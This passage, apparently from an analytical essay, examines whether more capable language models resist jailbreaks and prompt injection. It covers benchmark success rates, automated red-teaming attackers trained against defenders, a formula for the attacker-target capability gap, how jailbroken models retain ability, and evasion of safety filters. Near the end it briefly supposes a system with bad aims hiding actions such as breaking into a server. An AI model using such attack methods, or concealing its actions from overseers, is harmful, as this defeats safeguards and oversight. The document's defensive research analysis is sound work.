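Sonnet 4.5 was more capable than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, but on its own it was no harder to attack. Haiku 4.5 resisted attack slightly better than Sonnet 4.5, though the difference could be due to chance, and their order was reversed in Gray Swan's contest. Opus 4.5, the most capable of the four, was clearly the most robust. Attacks succeeded 1.7 times as often against the least robust model as against the most robust, while adding the improved safeguards cut the success rate by a factor of five to seven for every model.

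Newer models have done much better. Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times, up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and uses the results to update a benchmark. The version in Anthropic's September 2026 safety report contains 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models.

| Model | Attack success after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 15 |
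|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| Most other companies' leading models | – | – | 24% to 53% |

Fable 5.1 is more capable than Fable 5 on most of Anthropic's tests, and attackers succeeded about a sixth as often against it after 15 attempts. This fits the expectation that greater capability brings robustness. But Anthropic also trains its models to resist prompt injection and calls this one of its highest priorities, so the improvement could come from that training.

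The best result from another company is from Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model in Google's lighter and cheaper range. That result is hard to explain by capability alone. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model designed for quick, repetitive work, has improved too.

In these tests, the Claude models ran without safeguards aimed specifically at prompt injection, but general filters sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This doesn't seem to have affected the result, because attacks succeeded at about the same low rate on both. Other companies' models ran on those companies' public services, which may include extra protection.

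The benchmark also used a fixed set of attacks, and success rates rose when newer ones were added. The Decoder reported that in an earlier version, the success rates after 15 attempts were 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. With nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, they rose to 4.8% and 6.5%. Adding the general filters is unlikely to have raised the rates, so the newer attacks were probably more effective. Fable 5.1's 1.0% rate may rise in the same way once people have had time to attack the model.

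Anthropic's products add safeguards to the model's own resistance. In tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a coding agent, safeguards lowered the success rate of single attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser software. Attacks had succeeded about 4% of the time when Opus 5 browsed without the additional safeguards, so the model's own resistance does not fully explain the result.

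The most recent models continue the trend, although few detailed figures are available for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model was similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test the company reported. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports OpenAI's October figures, in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of indirect ones.

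Google's record is more mixed. Attacks from the late 2025 contest succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, though nobody had tailored them to the newer model. The security company PromptArmor says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one on which attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. Yet in July 2026, FAR.AI's tool could jailbreak Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. Evidently, resistance to prompt injection and resistance to jailbreaks don't have to improve together.

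The same is true of plain misuse, in which nobody disguises the request. Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). But when tested as an agent without extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other Claude model in the comparison.

### Is effort the explanation?

The best evidence for AISI's view comes from cases where capability stays the same and the defences change. AISI found that the same model was often much easier to jailbreak on other topics than on biological misuse, where companies had concentrated their work. The tests of Anthropic's browser assistant also separated the model from its safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold under two names. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and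 cybersecurity, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos for legitimate work in those fields. An attacker who wants help with a cyberattack would therefore face different obstacles in two equally capable systems.

FAR.AI's results support the same conclusion. It reported that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack, and that other developers already used defences against these attacks in their products. The strongest safeguards it tested had taken more than a year of steady investment. xAI and Google might be able to close most of the gap by copying these methods, without making their models more capable. FAR.AI has not tested this by adding the defences to Grok or Gemini and repeating its tests.

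These cases show that defences have a large effect, but not how well a more capable model would resist attack if its developer made the same effort. Companies do not publish what they spend on robustness, and AISI did not measure it, instead inferring effort largely from the defences that companies had deployed. This risks circular reasoning, because one can always suppose that a company with a robust model tried harder. A direct test would apply the same defensive training and filters to several models of different capability, then let attackers adapt to each.

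Howe and colleagues came closest to such a test with their much smaller classifiers. They found that larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to learn to resist attack. Capability might therefore make each hour of defensive work more effective, even if it provides little protection on its own. The filters are models too, so more capable ones might catch more attacks. Developers can also use capable models to find weaknesses before release, as OpenAI does with the automated attacker described in *GPT-Red* (2026).

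Capability can also lead to robustness when developers respond to it by adding safeguards. FAR.AI mentions a company that considered its model's abilities dangerous and delayed the launch until it could add stronger biological and cyber safeguards. If developers act this way, more capable models will tend to be better protected, but mainly in the areas their developers worry about and only while the developer controls the system. AISI found much less progress in safeguarding models with publicly available weights. Anyone can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off its monitors, and the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded.

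## Do more capable models help attackers or defenders more?

More capable models help both attackers and defenders. A given attacker finds a more capable model harder to jailbreak, but attackers also do better when they use more capable models. Developers have one advantage in that they can attack their next models with their best current ones, then retrain the new models before release. OpenAI's models have become much more resistant to prompt injection this way, though outside experts can still jailbreak them.

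### The gap between attacker and target

Tests of whether greater capability brings robustness often improve the target but keep the attacker the same. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied both. They had 22 open language models attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. The targets ranged from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. They first removed the attackers' safety training, since a model that refuses to write jailbreaks would look like a weak attacker. Each attacker then tried to get its targets to comply with 50 harmful requests, using automated methods that imitate human red-teamers and making up to 25 attempts at each request. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

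An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Attacks succeeded only slightly less often as targets approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, but the success rate fell quickly once targets scored higher than that.

Panfilov and colleagues therefore modelled success as depending on the capability gap between the two models. Let $a$ be the attacker's score, $t$ the target's score and $p$ the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. With the median values that they fitted across targets, their formula amounts to

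$$\frac{p}{1-p} \approx 0.45\left(\frac{a/(1-a)}{t/(1-t)}\right)^{1.73}$$

The large brackets compare the attacker's odds of answering a benchmark question correctly with the target's. When the two are equal, the attack succeeds on about 31% of requests. If the target doubles its odds, for instance by improving from 67% to 80% correct, the success rate falls to about 12%. If the attacker also doubles its odds, the rate returns to 31%. The formula therefore supports the expectation that greater capability brings robustness when the attacker's ability is fixed, but not when the attacker improves as much as the target.

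This symmetry is partly an assumption, because the formula gives the attacker's and the target's scores equal weight. The formula worked fairly well for most models. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family also predicted the results for leading closed models from OpenAI and Google. But Llama 3 models were generally harder to break than the curve for other families suggested, and four of the earliest Llama models were much harder. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to safety training. The Llama 2 models also refused some harmless requests, and the smaller Llama 3 model had apparently been through adversarial training.

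Without those four models, capability accounted for 83% of the variation in how vulnerable the targets were, compared with AISI's figure of about 10% for the 2025 contest. The two results are compatible because these targets covered a much wider range of capability than those in the contest. The most capable targets also faced only attackers weaker than themselves, while the contest drew skilled people who could invent new methods.

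### What the gap predicts for human attackers

The researchers also used the formula to forecast how well people would do against future models. If a human red-teamer scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, as they assumed, the formula implies a success rate of about 11% against a target that scores 95%, and less than 1% against one that scores 99%. Panfilov and colleagues mention a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI systems become impossible to jailbreak. They note that the forecast includes no empirical evidence for this, but they think current trends lead in that direction for the kind of attacks people write.

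The forecast depends on how well it represents human attackers. A score on academic questions measures skill at jailbreaking only indirectly, and the automated attackers started afresh with every request, whereas people reuse what worked before. The researchers found that better attack methods work across a larger capability gap, so a new method could delay the predicted decline. People can also use AI to increase their own ability.

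A model already in use may keep the same defences while attackers get better models, so Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open model appears. They found that a model's success as an attacker correlated more closely with its scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and engineering. They suspect that persuasion matters, although the correlation can't establish that.

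In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) instructed four reasoning models to jailbreak nine widely used models, then let them plan and hold the conversations on their own. They report a 97.14% overall success rate on 70 harmful requests. That is 68 out of 70, which suggests that a request counted as broken if any pairing of attacker and target succeeded, so a typical pairing may have done much worse. The result is better evidence that jailbreaking no longer takes much expertise than that every model is nearly defenceless.

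AI can also do research on attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working largely alone developed attack algorithms, mostly by recombining known ideas, and these outperformed more than 30 existing algorithms. Defenders can use the same kind of automation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs by repeated trial, to design better detectors of misuse and to find stronger attacks for testing.

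### What an attacker gains from a stronger model

Success rates don't measure how useful a jailbroken model is. A jailbreak can overcome a refusal and still produce poor answers, because the model has to process a long or disguised prompt as well as the question. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. If the tax stayed high on strong models, it would give some protection even when attacks succeed.

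Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much performance models lose when jailbroken. The study, done at Anthropic, used 28 jailbreaks and five scientific benchmarks, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five models tested, lost 33.1% of its usual score on average, while Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. Stronger models lose less partly because they are better at working out the request in a disguised prompt. On every benchmark, jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on average than the less capable Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

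Successful attacks on a stronger model can therefore become rarer without becoming less dangerous overall. An attacker's expected gain can be measured as the chance of success multiplied by the ability the model keeps after the attack. Haiku 4.5 keeps 66.9% of its ability and Opus 4.6 keeps 92.3%. If the two models were equally capable before the attack, the chance of success could be about a quarter lower on Opus 4.6 and the attacker would still gain as much. Opus 4.6 is more capable, so the chance could be even lower.

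The attacks reduced the models' performance more on tasks that require more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 12.0% on a test that relies mainly on recall. In a preliminary test of a longer task, a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent lost 40%. But the strongest automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's performance on the benchmarks by only 2%, and it got past Anthropic's filters at least 92% of the time on each of the three models that had them. Versions of the attack that were better at evading the filters did not reduce performance any further.

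Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, and included many jailbreaks that current filters would stop. One result from another company is consistent with theirs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.6% of a set of cybersecurity tasks normally, and 83.0% with the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search when the filters blocked nothing.

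### Training an attacker and defenders together

Developers can use a capable attacking model to train defenders. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, which starts from GPT-5.5 and trains against a varied group of defending models that are also learning. A defender works on an ordinary task, such as searching the web, and GPT-Red may alter one thing the defender will read. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender before choosing a final version. It earns a reward if the attack succeeds. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and still finishing its task, which discourages it from staying safe by refusing to do anything. The training used about as much computing power as a similar stage of training for OpenAI's commercial models.

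In a smaller controlled experiment, a defender trained against an attacker that was also learning. The defender's robustness on tests kept out of training rose almost steadily, and it rose faster and ended higher than when the attacker did not learn. The attacker's success rate climbed when it found a new strategy and dipped as the defender learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker generally did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender.

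The Go experiments had a similar design, but each adversary tended to rely on one kind of ring, so KataGo's training had little variety. OpenAI saw the same narrowing when it trained an attacker against a single defender. When the attacker trained against a group of defenders with different weaknesses, it learned to look for each one's weakness.

GPT-Red became a much better attacker than its general capability would suggest. OpenAI reports that in scenarios copied from Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, it found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also did much better than GPT-5.5, the model it started from. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that this kind of specialised training could undermine predictions based on general benchmark scores.

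OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections written by GPT-Red. An early GPT-Red had discovered a kind of attack that worked about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. The same kind of attack worked about 4% of the time on GPT-5.6. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability and no increase in needless refusals.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, tasks and one whole field of work kept out of training | GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the test |
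| Scenarios from the 2025 contest | GPT-Red, trying drafts on GPT-5.6 | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Replay of attacks from the 2025 contest | People attacking older models | None succeeded |
| Universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks | AISI's experts, attacking GPT-5.6 | Found in every round of testing |

The first row probably shows a higher failure rate than ordinary use would, because OpenAI trained on the weaker half of one set of attacks and kept the stronger half for the test. The failure rate is still substantial given that the test attacks came from the same model that supplied the training material, and OpenAI says that robustness "remains far from solved".

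### Attackers from outside the training loop

The contest replay used attacks from people who had no part in the training, but those attacks were fixed before GPT-5.6 existed. *Climbing the Hill* reports a harder test, in which an outside attacker trained directly against GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model in the same family, and succeeded on almost half of the tasks. The tasks differed from OpenAI's, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that resisting GPT-Red does not guarantee resisting another trained attacker.

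The model was less robust to jailbreaks. Before launch, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. AISI's experts still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its abilities. The experts had help that real attackers would lack, including access to the filters' exact rules and reasoning, so their times are not comparable with the seven hours that an AISI expert spent on the harder of two earlier systems.

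The difference between the two kinds of attack helps to separate capability from defensive training. On a fixed set of prompt injections in search results and tools, OpenAI reports that resistance rose from 69.7% for GPT-5.4 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Resistance to jailbreaks, without the filters, stayed about the same as for GPT-5.5. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks, and OpenAI describes its plans to extend the method to them. If greater capability alone had produced the gains, we would expect some improvement in both. (OpenAI calls its jailbreak test provisional, so a small improvement might have gone unnoticed.)

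These results are good evidence that capability helps once developers direct it at defence. The controlled experiment shows that training against an attacker that keeps learning works better than training against one that doesn't. OpenAI did not compare defenders of different sizes, so the experiment does not show whether a more capable defender learns more from the same attacks. OpenAI also did not publish a measurement like the offence-defence slope from Howe and colleagues, so we can't tell how much more compute an attacker would need each time OpenAI uses more compute for training.

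Developers have an advantage that the capability gap does not measure. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private and can use it on a new model before anyone else has access to that model. Attackers can train their own models, but fewer can afford a training run on that scale. This advantage is weaker for open models, which attackers can study for as long as they like.

### Can advanced systems repair themselves?

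The most ambitious version of the expectation is that advanced systems will find and fix their own weaknesses. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI considered this possible but thought even superintelligent systems might never become robust. In that case, they might constantly exploit one another, hold back for fear of retaliation, or agree to modify themselves so they could no longer attack each other. Automated research would also strengthen attackers. FAR.AI thought defenders would be more likely to win if some defences are hard to discover but almost impossible to break once found, as turned out to be the case in cryptography.

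OpenAI describes GPT-Red as a form of self-improvement because it uses today's models to make the next ones safer. This falls short of a deployed system noticing and removing its own weaknesses, since the repairs come in the next generation of models and people still chose the training tasks, the rewards and the limits on the attacker.

Two research systems come closer, though they update the defences around a model rather than the model itself. The method in *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) analyses an AI agent's failures and uses them to improve the agent's defences without human help. Because it learns from observed failures, an attack may have to succeed before the repair begins, and an attack that nobody notices may never lead to a repair. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that builds up its own knowledge of jailbreaks and refines it through feedback. The filter detected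 93.9% of attacks from more than ten known families. At that rate, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of getting at least one past the filter, though the model behind it might still refuse.

FAR.AI suggested that it might be easier for a system to detect exploitation and adapt to it while in use than to prevent it altogether, but warned that attackers could then influence what the system learns. A system may also learn to pass its tests without becoming safer, as some image classifiers did when adversarial training led to gradient masking.

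Self-repair could even be unwelcome in a system with bad aims. One commenter on the essay pointed out that people might use jailbreaks to make such a system reveal what it had already done, such as breaking into a server. Jailbreaks would no longer work on a system that could remove its own weaknesses.

The self-repair argument depends most on whether each repair makes the next attack harder to find. OpenAI's fixes cut the success rate of its best automated jailbreak from 10% to zero, and it also worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported. AISI still found new ones in each round and expected further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI did not publish how long each round took, so later jailbreaks may have taken more effort to find, but AISI's success in every round suggests that the repairs did more to remove particular attacks than to fix the weakness behind them.
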